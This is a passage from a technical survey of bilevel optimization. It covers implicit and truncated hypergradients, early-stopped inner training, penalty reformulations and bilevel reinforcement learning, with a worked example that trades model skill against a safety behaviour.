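The method can be inaccurate in directions that the sampled columns don't cover, because it takes the inverse there to be 1/α. Suppose the leader in the running example samples only the skill's column. Its estimate of the safety response is then 0.01/α, which is ten times too large for α = 0.001 and ten times too small for α = 0.1. The convergence theorem of Prakash and colleagues applies when columns are sampled with probability proportional to the square of their diagonal entries, which here means choosing the skill's column 9,999 times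 out of 10,000. The theorem also contains an error term that more training can't remove. Reducing that term to ε takes a number of columns that grows with the full size of H divided by ε⁴, so at high accuracy the theorem doesn't guarantee any saving over using all of H.

### From inner error to gradient error

Even with a perfect solver, inner error still produces gradient error. Ghadimi and Wang bound how much. If ŷ is the follower's computed answer,

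gradient error ≤ C · ‖ŷ − y*(x)‖, with C = a + b/μ + c/μ²,

where μ is the lowest curvature of g in y, and a, b and c depend on other properties of f and g. The constant c is the product of three quantities: the size of the leader's slope ∇ᵧf, the strength of the coupling between x and y, and the rate at which the follower's curvature changes from place to place.

The 1/μ² comes from inverting the Hessian at the wrong point. The difference between the two inverses is

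H(ŷ)⁻¹ − H(y*)⁻¹ = H(ŷ)⁻¹ [H(y*) − H(ŷ)] H(y*)⁻¹,

and each inverse can be as large as 1/μ. Suppose the curvature in some direction is 0.01 at the optimum and 0.02 where training stopped. The computed response is then half the true one. The same difference of 0.01 would hardly matter in a direction with curvature 1. At μ = 0.01, the last term of C multiplies the inner error by 10,000c.

The bound can be very pessimistic. In the running example the curvature is constant, so c is zero, but the b/μ term still makes C about 300, while the actual gradient error is at most about 3.2 times the inner error. The gap arises because the bound assumes that the leader's influence is strongest where the follower is flattest, but in the example the leader's influence on y2 is as weak as the curvature in that direction.

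To use the bound, a leader also needs to know the inner error. *Bilevel Learning via Strategically Inexact Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Salehi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025) shows how to bound this error in image reconstruction, where the leader tunes a reconstruction method and the follower reconstructs the images. The paper splits the gradient error into a part from the follower's inner error, with a constant that grows like 1/μ², and a part from the unsolved remainder of the linear system, with a constant that grows like 1/μ. The remainder can be measured directly, and strong convexity bounds the inner error by the length of the follower's remaining slope divided by μ. A program can therefore check its gradient error at every step. For a given slope, however, the worst-case gradient error grows like 1/μ³, because the bound on the inner error adds another factor of 1/μ.

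They report that practitioners in their field typically run the follower for a fixed number of iterations instead, which leaves the accuracy of the gradient uncontrolled. For noisy gradients, they prove that shrinking the permitted error like k^(−1/4) over k leader steps gives the best rate their analysis allows, and the hypergradient then shrinks at the same rate. For noise-free problems, *Hyperparameter optimization with approximate gradient* (2016) had already proved convergence to a stationary point, provided the permitted errors have a finite sum, as they do when they shrink like 1/k². A fixed tolerance satisfies neither this condition nor the k^(−1/4) schedule.

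None of this is available for a large neural network in training, because the check requires a known positive μ.

### When the follower has many optima

If the follower has several optima, the formula describes how one of them shifts when x changes, but not whether a small change in x might send training to a different one. Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *A Validation-Driven Bilevel Optimization Method for Mesh-Free PDE Solvers*, handle this by fixing one smoothly moving stationary point of the follower and measuring everything relative to it. Near that point they need only an invertible Hessian, not convexity. They show that the gradient error is then exactly the sum of three terms, which come from stopping the follower's training early, damping, and solving the linear system inexactly. But the stationary point need not be the follower's best solution, or even a minimum.

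Flat directions are another problem. If the 0.01 in the running example becomes 0, the response of y2 is 0/0, but a Neumann series or a damped inverse still returns zero. Zero is correct if the follower always starts from the same value of y2, but it gives no information about the other optimal answers that a pessimistic leader has to account for.

A unique follower optimum doesn't guarantee that the hypergradient exists either. The smooth example of Song and colleagues reduces to a follower that minimizes ½y⁴ − xy, whose only solution is y = (x/2)^(1/3). At x = 0, the follower's curvature is zero and the derivative of its solution with respect to x is infinite. With the leader's loss they chose, the hypergradient doesn't exist there.

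The formula can also approve a point that no trained follower would occupy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Solve Bilevel Optimization with Nonconvex Lower Levels, We Need Second-Order Stationarity*, give an example with

f = (x − 2)² + y² and g = ¼y⁴ − ½xy².

For positive x, the follower's best responses are y = √x and y = −√x. The slope of the follower's objective is also zero at y = 0, but that point is a local maximum. The leader's true loss for positive x is (x − 2)² + x, which has a minimum of 1.75 at x = 1.5. If the leader accepts any point where the follower's slope is zero, it chooses x = 2 and y = 0, where its loss appears to be 0. The implicit gradient is also zero there, so the search stops, even though the true loss at x = 2 is 2.

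In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, four earlier methods ended at such points. Their own method adds small random perturbations to the follower's training so that it moves away from these points, and uses a damped Hessian to compute the hypergradient. They prove that their measure of error falls like T^(−2/5) over T iterations. If every saddle point has a direction of strictly negative curvature, the follower ends at a local minimum. This improves on the earlier methods, but a local minimum may still be far from the follower's best response. If the follower is an attacker in a minimax problem, the harm found at a local minimum is therefore only a lower bound on the harm the attacker could cause.

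### Differentiating through the last K steps

Instead of solving the linear system, the leader can differentiate through the follower's training. One step of gradient descent is y_{t+1} = y_t − γ∇ᵧg(x, y_t). A small change in x alters this step directly, by −γ∇²ᵧₓ g times the change. It also alters y_t through the earlier steps, and the new step multiplies that change in y_t by I − γH. Applying the chain rule backward from the final step therefore gives a sum with one term per step, where each term has one more factor of I − γH than the term for the following step.

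Doing this for T steps requires storing T copies of the follower's weights. According to Shaban and colleagues, saving only some copies and recomputing the rest cuts the number stored to about √T but roughly doubles the computing time. Truncation keeps only the last K terms of the sum, so it needs K copies. If the follower has converged, H is the same at each of these steps, and the K terms are exactly the first K terms of the Neumann series. *Optimizing Millions of Hyperparameters by Implicit Differentiation* (2019) proves that, in the limit of unlimited training to a fixed point, differentiating through the training gives the implicit gradient.

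For a strongly convex follower with lowest curvature μ, Shaban and colleagues prove that the gradient error from truncation is at most

(1 − γμ)^K / (γμ),

times the size of the leader's slope and of the follower's direct reaction to x. The error falls exponentially in K, so a K of order log(1/ε) is enough for an error of ε. But the logarithm comes with a factor of about 1/(γμ). In the running example this factor is 100, and recovering 99% of the safety response takes 459 steps.

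If g is strongly convex only around the follower's last few iterates, their bound is multiplied by 2^(T−K+1), because each earlier step might have doubled the effect of a change in x. For T = 100 and K = 10, this factor is about 2.5 × 10²⁷. The theory therefore supports short truncation when g is strongly convex throughout, but gives almost no guarantee for a long training run that reaches a strongly convex region only at the end.

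One-step differentiation is the extreme case K = 1. Its accuracy depends on the follower's algorithm. Newton's method, which rescales each step by the inverse curvature, removes the influence of earlier steps near the optimum, so the last step contains the whole derivative. Gradient descent with step size 1 does the same for the skill in the running example, but not for the safety behaviour. *One-step differentiation of iterative algorithms* (2023) compares how much computation one-step differentiation and the alternatives need. It notes that one-step and implicit differentiation need about the same amount with Newton's method, which has to solve a linear system of its own.

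### When truncation still finds the right answer

The leader can converge to an exact stationary point of its objective even when its gradient is inexact. Shaban and colleagues prove this for any K ≥ 1, provided that the follower trains long enough with small enough steps and four further conditions hold. First, the objective g must be twice continuously differentiable. Second, the problem must be deterministic. Third, the leader must be able to push the follower's update in any direction, which requires at least as many leader variables as follower variables. Fourth, any direct effect of x on the leader's loss must not work strongly against its effect through the follower.

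The running example fails the condition on directions because one leader variable steers two follower variables. Suppose the leader instead had separate controls, x1 for y1 and x2 for y2. The gradient truncated at K = 10 would then be x1 − 1 in the first control and 0.0956 · 3(x2 + 1) in the second. The second entry is far too small, but both entries are zero only at the exact solution, x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, so truncation would only slow the leader down. With a single control, the leader has to trade skill off against safety, and truncation changes the solution by scaling down one side of that tradeoff.

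Leaders in safety work usually face a larger version of the single-control problem. For example, someone who chooses sampling weights for a few dozen data sources controls far fewer variables than the model being trained has. Shaban and colleagues saw this failure in their experiment on cleaning corrupted training labels, which had 5,000 leader variables and 7,850 follower variables. The true gradient levelled off above zero for every truncated version.

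The condition on direct effects matters too. In the version with two controls, adding a penalty of ½x2² for extreme settings to the leader's objective moves the exact solution to x2 = −0.75. The truncated gradient includes the penalty's full effect but only 9.6% of the safety benefit, so the leader settles at x2 ≈ −0.22. With K = 1, it settles at −0.03. Running the leader for longer doesn't help, because the bias is constant. Shaban and colleagues prove that such cases exist even when all their other conditions hold. Hyperparameter selection and data reweighting usually avoid this problem, because x has no direct effect on their validation loss.

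### Stopping the follower after K steps

Truncation can also mean stopping the follower's training itself after K steps. The leader differentiates through all K steps, so it computes the exact gradient of the truncated objective, which differs from the true objective.

In the running example with step size 1, ten steps from zero bring y1 to x and y2 to 0.0956x. The leader then minimizes

½(x − 1)² + 1.5(0.0956x + 1)²,

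whose minimum is at x ≈ 0.69. The loss it reports there is 1.75. If the follower goes on training, y2 drifts up to 0.69 and the loss becomes 4.35.

Compare a leader who trains the follower fully but differentiates through only the last ten steps. It sets the gradient

(x − 1) + 0.0956 · 3(x + 1)

to zero and picks x ≈ 0.55. Its choice is also poor, with a true cost of 3.72. But 3.72 is also the loss it measures, because its follower has converged. The table gives both methods for other values of K.

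| K | Full training, last K steps differentiated: x | Reported loss and true cost | Training stopped after K steps: x | Reported loss | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 5.66 | 0.97 | 1.53 | 5.82 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 3.72 | 0.69 | 1.75 | 4.35 |
| 100 | −0.31 | 1.57 | −0.41 | 1.82 | 1.52 |
| 500 | −0.50 | 1.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

Differentiating through too few steps misdirects the search, but the reported loss is still accurate, so the failure can be detected. If the reported loss is 3.72, for example, evaluating x = 0 gives a loss of 2, which suggests that something is wrong with the gradient. Stopping the follower early misdirects the search and also makes the reported loss inaccurate. At K = 1 the reported loss is 1.53, almost exactly the best achievable true loss of 1.5, while the true loss is 5.82. The computation shows no sign of this error because the gradient is exact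 and the optimizer has converged.

The reported loss can also be too high. At K = 100, the early-stopped leader reports 1.82 when the true loss is 1.52, because the follower hasn't yet become as safe as it eventually will. The leader can't tell from the report alone whether the loss is too high or too low, but it can find out by training the follower to convergence once at the chosen x. This requires one full run instead of one for every leader step. The check works when the leader can reproduce the follower's training, but it is less conclusive when the follower is an attacker whose methods and effort the leader has to guess.

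Early stopping is sometimes correct. Shaban and colleagues treat the follower's training algorithm, including its number of steps, as part of the problem. If the deployed model really will train for ten steps from the same starting point, 1.75 is the right figure, and the implicit gradient is the gradient of a different problem. The error appears when someone continues the training. A developer may keep to a fixed schedule, but an attacker who fine-tunes a stolen or published model has no reason to stop where the defender's simulation did. In experiments on hyperparameter selection, researchers have measured the resulting preference for settings that give good results early in training, which they call short-horizon bias.

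### First-order and straight-through shortcuts

The approximations that require the least computation leave out how the follower's update depends on the leader. One of them treats the trained follower as a constant and keeps only the direct term ∇ₓf. That term is zero when x affects the leader's loss only through the follower, so the leader never moves from its starting point. Song and colleagues describe this failure in an existing method for solving differential equations, where a regularization weight stays at its initial value throughout training if it appears only in the follower's objective.

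The shortcut is more plausible when the leader chooses the follower's starting point, as in training a model that someone else will fine-tune. Each fine-tuning step adds a correction to the previous weights, and the correction depends on those weights. The first-order version computes the corrections but treats them as constants when differentiating. Under this approximation, the final weights change one for one with the initial weights, so the leader applies the gradient at the fine-tuned model directly to the original model. A straight-through estimator generalizes this by running an operation as usual but differentiating as if it were the identity. Some methods for training safeguards against simulated fine-tuning use this estimator.

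The error is easy to calculate for a quadratic follower. If fine-tuning starts at x and pulls a weight toward a with curvature h, then after K steps

y_K = a + (1 − γh)^K (x − a).

The true derivative with respect to x is (1 − γh)^K, and the shortcut replaces it with 1. For γ = 1 and K = 10, the true value is 0.90 at a curvature of 0.01, so the shortcut is close. At a curvature of 1 the true value is 0, because fine-tuning erases the starting point in one step. The shortcut's error is therefore largest for the weights that fine-tuning changes fastest, where it counts protections that the attacker will have undone. It is accurate when fine-tuning barely changes the model, but those are also the weakest attacks on a safeguard.

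The shortcut can also err toward too much safety. In the running example, the follower's converged answer moves one for one with x, so assuming a derivative of 1 gives the exact hypergradient. If training stops after ten steps, the same assumption drives x down to −1.55. The model is then safer than necessary, and the true cost is 3.72 because the leader has given up too much skill.

### Updating leader and follower together

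Single-loop methods skip the separate training runs. At each iteration, they take one step to update the leader's choice x, the follower's answer y and the estimate v of the linear system's solution. When x changes slowly, y*(x) does too, so y can stay close to it. These methods are popular because each leader step takes little compute, but the lag between y and y*(x) reduces accuracy to some degree.

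*On the Convergence of Single-Loop Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with Approximate Implicit Differentiation* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound for strongly convex followers and noisy gradients. To bring the hypergradient down to length ε, the method needs on the order of κ¹⁴/ε⁴ evaluations of gradients and Hessian-vector products, where κ is the condition number. The dependence on ε is as good as for ordinary training with noisy gradients, but κ¹⁴ is 10²⁸ at κ = 100. Real runs may do far better than the bound, though at that condition number the theorem doesn't cover any feasible run.

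Pan and Yang (2026), in *Optimal Stochastic Bilevel Optimization with First-Order Oracles*, avoid second derivatives by estimating each Hessian-vector product from differences between the follower's gradients at several nearby points. If g has p orders of smoothness in y beyond the basic requirement that its gradient exist and vary smoothly, their method needs on the order of 1/ε^(4+2/p) gradient evaluations. They prove that no method restricted to noisy gradients can improve on this exponent. The exponent is 6 for p = 1, as in the earlier bounds for noisy gradients, falls to 5 for p = 2, and approaches 4 as p grows. ReLU networks don't benefit, because their gradients jump wherever a unit switches on or off.

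Salehi and colleagues point out that the analyses of single-loop methods don't monitor or certify the follower's error during a run. The theorems bound the hypergradient on average over all iterations, or at an iterate picked at random. A small hypergradient means that the leader can gain little from small changes to x, but the true loss may still be high, and the loss computed with the lagging y may be far from it.

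### Convergence under weaker convexity

All these rates assume a positive lowest curvature. *Bilevel Optimization with Lower-Level Uniform Convexity* relaxes this assumption to allow objectives that rise at least as fast as the r-th power of the distance from their minimum, for some r of 2 or more. Strong convexity is the case r = 2. For larger r, the curvature at the minimum can be zero, in which case the ordinary implicit gradient would require dividing by zero.

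In the paper's example, the follower minimizes ¼y⁴ − y sin x and the leader's loss is y³. The follower's answer is the cube root of sin x, which has an infinite derivative at x = 0. But the leader's loss is flat enough in y there to cancel this effect, so substituting the follower's answer into it gives sin x, which is smooth everywhere. In the counterexample of Song and colleagues, the follower's answer is also a cube root, but the leader's loss has a nonzero slope in y at the same point, so the hypergradient doesn't exist. A follower objective that is flat at its minimum is therefore tolerable only if the leader's loss is correspondingly insensitive to the follower's answer, which is an explicit assumption of the theorem.

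Under that assumption and further smoothness conditions, the paper's algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε^(5r−6) evaluations, up to logarithmic factors. For r = 2 this is the familiar 1/ε⁴. For r = 4, as in the example, it is 1/ε¹⁴, so halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by more than 16,000. The assumption is also awkward for safety because it excludes behaviours that training barely constrains but that matter a great deal to the leader.

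## Theory of penalty reformulations

Implicit gradients and truncation both require the derivative of the follower's response with respect to the leader's decision. Penalty methods avoid that derivative by letting the leader choose the follower's response too, with a penalty that grows as the response falls further short of the follower's optimum. This requires only ordinary gradients, but if the penalty is too weak, the leader's solution relies on a response that the real follower would not choose.

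### The value-function reformulation

Let g*(x) be the lowest value of g(x, y) that the follower can reach for a given x. Theorists call g* the value function. The shortfall g(x, y) − g*(x) is never negative, and it is zero exactly when y is optimal. The bilevel problem is therefore the same as

minimize f(x, y) over x and y, subject to g(x, y) − g*(x) ≤ 0.

A penalty method drops the constraint and charges for the shortfall instead:

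minimize f(x, y) + γ[g(x, y) − g*(x)] over x and y.

From here on, γ is the penalty parameter and no longer a step size. Let F_γ(x) be the lowest penalized loss for a given x. Under suitable conditions its gradient is

∇F_γ(x) = ∇ₓf(x, y_γ) + γ[∇ₓg(x, y_γ) − ∇ₓg(x, z)],

where z minimizes g and y_γ minimizes the penalized loss. No second derivatives appear. The method trains two copies of the follower, one on its own objective and one with a slight pull toward what the leader wants, and compares them. As γ grows, γ(y_γ − z) approaches −H⁻¹∇ᵧf, which an implicit gradient gets by solving a linear system. Kwon, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *On Penalty Methods for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization and First-Order Stochastic Approximation*, describe the result as a finite difference in σ = 1/γ.

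This approach is attractive for language models because developers can reuse their existing training code, although they need memory for a second copy of the model. Some methods for selecting a language model's training data work this way. The approach is even more attractive when the follower is trained by reinforcement learning, because second derivatives then require either a model of the environment or a prohibitive number of samples, as Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*.

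Lu and Mei (2023), in *First-order penalty methods for bilevel optimization*, point out that the penalized problem is a minimax problem:

minimize over x and y the maximum over z of f(x, y) + γ[g(x, y) − g(x, z)].

A penalty method whose y is fully optimized can understate the leader's loss but not overstate it, much as a weak attack understates the worst case. The follower's true answer has no shortfall, so the leader can always choose it with zero penalty, and F_γ(x) can't exceed the true loss F(x). If z is under-trained, g(x, z) is too high, which lowers the reported loss further.

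### The running example with a penalty

In the running example g*(x) = 0, and minimizing over y1 and y2 by hand gives

F_γ(x) = ½ · γ/(γ + 1) · (x − 1)² + 1.5 · γ/(γ + 300) · (x + 1)².

This is the true cost except for the two fractions. The 300 is the ratio of the leader's curvature in the safety behaviour to the follower's, 3/0.01. The same ratio for skill is 1. At γ = 10, this cost keeps 91% of the weight on skill but only 3% of the weight on safety.

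| γ | Leader's x | Safety behaviour y2 in the penalized solution | Penalized loss | True cost at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | −0.94 | 0.17 | 4.92 |
| 100 | 0.14 | −0.72 | 0.85 | 2.31 |
| 1,000 | −0.40 | −0.54 | 1.39 | 1.52 |
| 10,000 | −0.49 | −0.50 | 1.49 | 1.50 |
| Exact problem | −0.50 | −0.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

At γ = 10, the solution combines x = 0.81 with an almost perfectly safe model. The follower's shortfall is only 0.015, because its objective hardly depends on y2, so the leader accepts a penalty of 0.15 to avoid a safety loss of 4.9. Training the model fully at x = 0.81 would bring y2 to 0.81. As with early stopping, one full training run at the chosen x reveals the error.

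γ therefore has to be large compared with 300, not just large compared with 1. For a neural network nobody knows the corresponding ratio, and it is highest for behaviours that matter a lot to the leader and that training shapes only weakly.

### Why not make γ enormous?

A large γ makes the penalized loss a steep, narrow valley. Changing y1 alone adds about γ/2 times the square of the change to the leader's loss, while moving x, y1 and y2 together adds no penalty. In the running example, the largest curvature of the joint loss is about 2γ and the smallest stays near 1. Their ratio is about 38 at γ = 10 and about 1,600 at γ = 1,000. Gradient descent on all three variables is stable only with a step size below about 1/γ, so it moves slowly along the valley floor.

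In the convergence theorem of *On Penalty-based Bilevel Gradient Descent Method* (Shen, Xiao and Chen, 2023), reaching accuracy ε takes a penalty weight γ of order ε^(−0.5) and on the order of ε^(−1.5) iterations. This is γ times the 1/ε iterations that gradient descent needs on an ordinary smooth problem. A common remedy is to start with a small γ and raise it gradually. With noisy gradients, Kwon and colleagues save a factor of about 1/ε this way.

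The steepness is in the joint loss, not F_γ. In the running example, the curvature of F_γ never exceeds 4 for any γ, so a leader who re-solves for y_γ and z at every step can take steps of ordinary size. *On Finding Small Hyper-Gradients in Bilevel Optimization* proves that this nested version needs only about 1/ε² gradient evaluations to reduce the hypergradient to length ε. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Nonconvex Bilevel Optimization under PŁ Conditions*, reach the same rate without knowing the problem's constants in advance. They report that this rate matches the best methods that use second derivatives, and that the joint method of Shen, Xiao and Chen needs about 1/ε³.

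### The best achievable accuracy

The nested version has its own difficulty with large γ, because its gradient multiplies the difference between two trained followers, and therefore their errors, by γ. In the running example with γ = 1,000 and x = −0.4, if training leaves z2 at −0.3, the slope ∇ₓg(x, z) is wrong by 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. The leader's gradient is then wrong by 1, enough to shift its solution by 0.3. At γ = 10, the same training error would change the gradient by only 0.01.

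Writing σ for 1/γ and δ for the inner error, the two effects add up to

gradient error ≤ Cσ + Lδ/σ.

Cσ is the bias from charging a finite price. Kwon and colleagues prove that it is of order σ/μ³, where μ measures how sharply the follower's objective rises away from its optimum, and that the bias in the loss itself is of order σ/μ. Lδ/σ is the amplified inner error, with L the rate at which ∇ₓg changes with y. (A smaller term, proportional to δ alone, comes from f.)

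Lowering σ shrinks one term and inflates the other. The sum is smallest where the two are equal, at σ = √(Lδ/C), and its value there is

2√(CLδ).

The best accuracy this bound allows is therefore of order √δ. For errors in y2 near the exact solution of the running example, C is about 450 and L is 0.01, so the bound is about 4.2√δ. An inner error of 0.01 gives a gradient error of up to 0.42 at the best penalty parameter, γ ≈ 2,100. Reducing the inner error a hundredfold lowers this bound only tenfold, to 0.042, and only if the leader also raises γ to about 21,000. By contrast, an implicit gradient with an exact linear solve has an error proportional to δ.

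How much this matters depends on how quickly δ falls. If the follower's training converges exponentially, going from δ to δ² takes only twice as many steps. The increase is much larger with noisy samples, because n samples typically leave an error of order 1/√n. A gradient error of ε requires δ ≈ ε², so each leader step needs about 1/ε⁴ samples instead of 1/ε².

### When penalized solutions match bilevel ones

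Shen, Xiao and Chen compare the penalized problem with a relaxed bilevel problem in which the follower may fall short of the optimum by up to s. They assume that the leader's loss changes at a bounded rate in y and that the follower's objective is smooth and satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) steepness condition. If γ is at least of order 1/√s, every global solution of the penalized problem is also a global solution of the relaxed problem for some shortfall of at most s. The PL condition also keeps the relaxed follower's answer within a distance of order √s of an optimal one, and the best relaxed value differs from the true one by a similar amount. These bounds exclude cases like Beck and colleagues' example.

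The order 1/√s is the best possible. For example, if f = y and g = y², the exact solution is y = 0, but the penalized solution is y = −1/(2γ), which has a shortfall of 1/(4γ²).

Local solutions match under the same assumptions, which is the more useful result because gradient methods rarely find global ones. But it depends on which penalty the leader uses. A tempting alternative charges for the squared length of the follower's gradient, which needs no second copy of the follower. Shen, Xiao and Chen show how it can fail with

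f = sin²(y − 2π/3) and g = y² + 2 sin² y.

The follower's only optimum is y = 0, where the leader's loss is 0.75. But y = 2π/3 is a local minimum of the penalized loss for every γ, because the follower's curvature is zero there and small moves don't reduce the penalty. At this point, f = 0 and the penalty is about 6γ. Checking the penalty separately would reveal the problem, but checking only for convergence would not. The value-function penalty has no such false solution in this example.

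Without the PL condition or convexity, the match may hold only for stationary points. *SUN-DSBO* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty that compares y with the best follower answer near it, which makes nonconvex followers tractable. For general nonconvex followers, the resulting constraint requires only that the follower's slope be zero, so it again allows the false solution from Zhang and colleagues' example, x = 2 and y = 0. The full value-function penalty would measure a shortfall of 1 at that point, but only if the comparison copy z finds the follower's real optimum. If z also starts at 0, it stays there.

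### Exact penalties

In the table above, no finite γ gives exactly −0.5. The slope of the shortfall is zero at the follower's optimum, so a small departure from it adds almost nothing to the penalty, while the leader's gain is proportional to the departure. The leader therefore always does better with some departure than with none.

A penalty with a kink at the optimum removes this incentive. Shen, Xiao and Chen also analyse a nonsmooth penalty, for which a fixed γ suffices at every accuracy and the number of iterations falls from order ε^(−1.5) to 1/ε. In the running example one can charge for the length of the follower's gradient, without squaring it:

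γ√[(y1 − x)² + (0.01(y2 − x))²].

This gives exactly x = −0.5 once γ exceeds about 150. The threshold is the length of the vector v = (−1.5, 150) from the implicit-gradient calculation. The theorem requires the length of the follower's gradient to be convex in y, which is true for a quadratic follower but not for neural networks in general. An optimizer also has to handle the kink, where an ordinary gradient doesn't exist.

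The flat slope corresponds to a failure of regularity conditions in constrained optimization theory. Standard results assume these conditions on the constraints to keep the multipliers bounded. Bai, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Limiting Stationarity of Regularized Gap-Function Reformulations for Bilevel Optimization with Unbounded Multipliers*, note that value-function constraints generally violate them, so the multipliers may grow without limit. They prove that when the follower's problem is convex and constrained, limits of approximately stationary points still satisfy a weak form of stationarity but may fail a stronger one. They restore the stronger form by adding a slack variable and a second penalty parameter.

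### The conditions that nonconvex followers break

The gradient bound of Kwon and colleagues requires the combined objective σf + g to be steep near its solutions for every σ from zero up to some positive value. The leader's loss f can therefore break the condition even when the follower's objective g is well behaved. The condition ensures that the set of solutions moves smoothly as x and σ change.

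A penalized loss can be misleading when the follower's best response jumps. Suppose x and y lie between −1 and 1, the leader's loss is f = x² + y², and the follower minimizes g = xy. The follower picks y = −1 when x is positive and y = 1 when x is negative, so the leader's true loss is x² + 1 at every nonzero x. At x = 0 every y is optimal for the follower, and an optimistic leader, who assumes ties are broken in the leader's favor, gets a loss of 0. With penalty weight γ, the penalized loss has a dip of width 4/γ around this point, which narrows as γ grows but never disappears. A gradient method that enters the dip can reach a penalized loss near 0, even though the leader's true loss is above 1 if x is even slightly different from 0.

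When the follower has constraints, strong convexity of its problem doesn't guarantee that the leader's true objective is differentiable. If the follower minimizes (y − x)² over −1 ≤ y ≤ 1, its best response stops increasing once x reaches 1. A leader that wants to maximize y therefore has a true objective with a kink at x = 1.

A natural remedy is to add a quadratic term to the follower's objective to make it strongly convex. Ma and colleagues tried this with two existing methods on a data-cleaning task with clothing images. Accuracy fell as the term grew, but a small term doesn't guarantee convexity. Adding the term also changes the follower's problem, which introduces model error if the deployed model trains without it.

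### Reinforcement-learning followers

In reinforcement learning, the follower is a policy that picks actions in a sequence of states to maximize its return, the expected sum of rewards with later ones discounted. The leader's variable x sets the reward, as in learning from human preferences. The return isn't convex in the policy. Researchers have proved PL-type inequalities for it, but the constants in these inequalities depend on the policy and may get arbitrarily close to zero during training.

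*Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF* (Shen, Yang and Chen, 2024) derives penalties from the structure of the decision problem. The value penalty is the best return the follower could achieve minus the return of its policy. The Bellman penalty uses the return the follower would get by taking each action once and acting optimally afterwards. In each state, it measures how far the policy's expected return, calculated from these values, falls short of the best choice. Both penalties allow a regularization term, such as a reward for keeping the policy random.

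A global or local solution of the penalized problem is provably a corresponding solution of the bilevel problem, except that the follower may fall short of its optimum by a small amount s. The value penalty needs a weight γ of order 1/s, and the Bellman penalty needs one of order 1/√s, with s measured differently for each penalty. For s = 0.0001, these weights are 10,000 and 100, ignoring constants. The Bellman penalty needs a smaller weight because regularization makes it strongly convex in the action probabilities. The algorithm repeatedly solves the follower's problem and needs on the order of γ/ε leader steps, up to a logarithmic factor, to reach accuracy ε. The method also extends to followers who play a zero-sum game against each other, where the penalty is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best reply.

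The theory covers finite sets of states and actions. Shen, Yang and Chen tested the algorithm in simulations of a leader-follower game, learning from human feedback, and incentive design, and report that it works well in all three. These results support the method as an optimizer, but a safety guarantee would also need a bound on the remaining shortfall in each run. The theorem provides that bound only if the run has found a local or global solution.

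Regularizing the follower's policy also introduces error. Suppose the follower chooses between two actions in a single state, and their rewards differ by r. With an entropy bonus of weight τ, it picks the better action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−r/τ)). When r and τ are both 0.1, this is 73%, whereas an unregularized follower always picks the better action. Lowering τ reduces the error but makes the follower's response to r steeper. The slope at r = 0 is 1/(4τ), and the response becomes a jump as τ approaches zero.

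Zeng and colleagues lower τ gradually while updating leader and follower together. They prove that this method converges to a stationary point of the unregularized problem, again for finite states and actions. In the limit, the follower breaks ties by choosing the most random of its optimal policies, which is neither the optimistic nor the pessimistic convention. Their algorithm found better solutions than comparable methods in tests on a grid world and on a small language model trained to write happy tweets. Keeping τ fixed in these tests generally gave worse solutions to the original problem.

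### Recent sample bounds

Removing regularization greatly increases the number of samples needed. To bring the hypergradient down to length ε, Zeng and colleagues' method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ samples with τ fixed and 1/ε²⁰ with τ going to zero. Halving ε then multiplies the number of samples by 64 in the first case and by about a million in the second.

Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved the 1/ε⁶ rate for continuous states and actions. Their bound on the squared gradient error has a term of order σ², plus terms from unfinished training and sampling that are divided by σ², so a smaller σ reduces the first term but increases the others. Balancing them takes about 1/ε⁴ samples for each of 1/ε² leader steps. The proof assumes that a PL condition holds with the same constant for all policies and rewards.

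*Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail even for smooth policies that give every action a positive probability. In its counterexample, the follower's slope is zero at a suboptimal policy. The paper replaces the assumption with a strong enough penalty for departing from a fixed reference policy, which creates curvature near that policy, and lowers the sample count to about 1/ε⁴. The reduction comes from evaluating the two nearby policies on the same sampled trajectories, suitably weighted, so that most of the noise is common to both and cancels before the division by σ.

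*Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity* (2026) obtains the same rate without a penalty, and drops a PL condition on the leader's objective that the earlier penalty analysis assumed. Neither result covers a follower with its own constraints, such as a cap on unsafe actions. *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (2026) notes that most analyses in this field assume an unconstrained follower.

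The follower in the improved penalty result is also restricted to the best policy within a fixed distance of the reference policy. Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal prove that with high probability their iterates stay inside this region, and their algorithm returns its starting point if a check at any step fails. Under an additional PL condition, the restricted follower is also the best policy in a larger region. Without that condition, a better policy may exist outside the original region, and a follower trained to stay less close to the reference policy could reach it.

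## Small experiments on hyperparameter selection and early-stopped inner training

The theory so far bounds the error of an approximate leader. When a problem is small enough to train to completion many times, researchers can measure this error directly, and they have often done so for hyperparameter selection. In these experiments, a leader's choice can score well at first and poorly later, either because the leader stopped the follower's training too early or because it never restarted that training from scratch.

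### Choosing a safety setting by its trained result

Hyperparameter selection in its simplest form is the problem

minimize V(w*(λ)) over λ, where w*(λ) minimizes L(w) + λR(w).

The follower trains weights w on a training loss L plus a penalty R, and the leader picks λ by the validation loss V. The safety form has the same kind of follower but a different leader:

minimize the task loss of w*(λ) over λ, subject to harm(w*(λ)) ≤ c.

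Here λ could be the weight on a safety loss in fine-tuning, or in unlearning, which trains a model to lose specific knowledge. It could also be a multiplier on the cost of violations in reinforcement learning. In preference training it could be the KL weight, which charges a model for moving away from a reference model. (KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ.)

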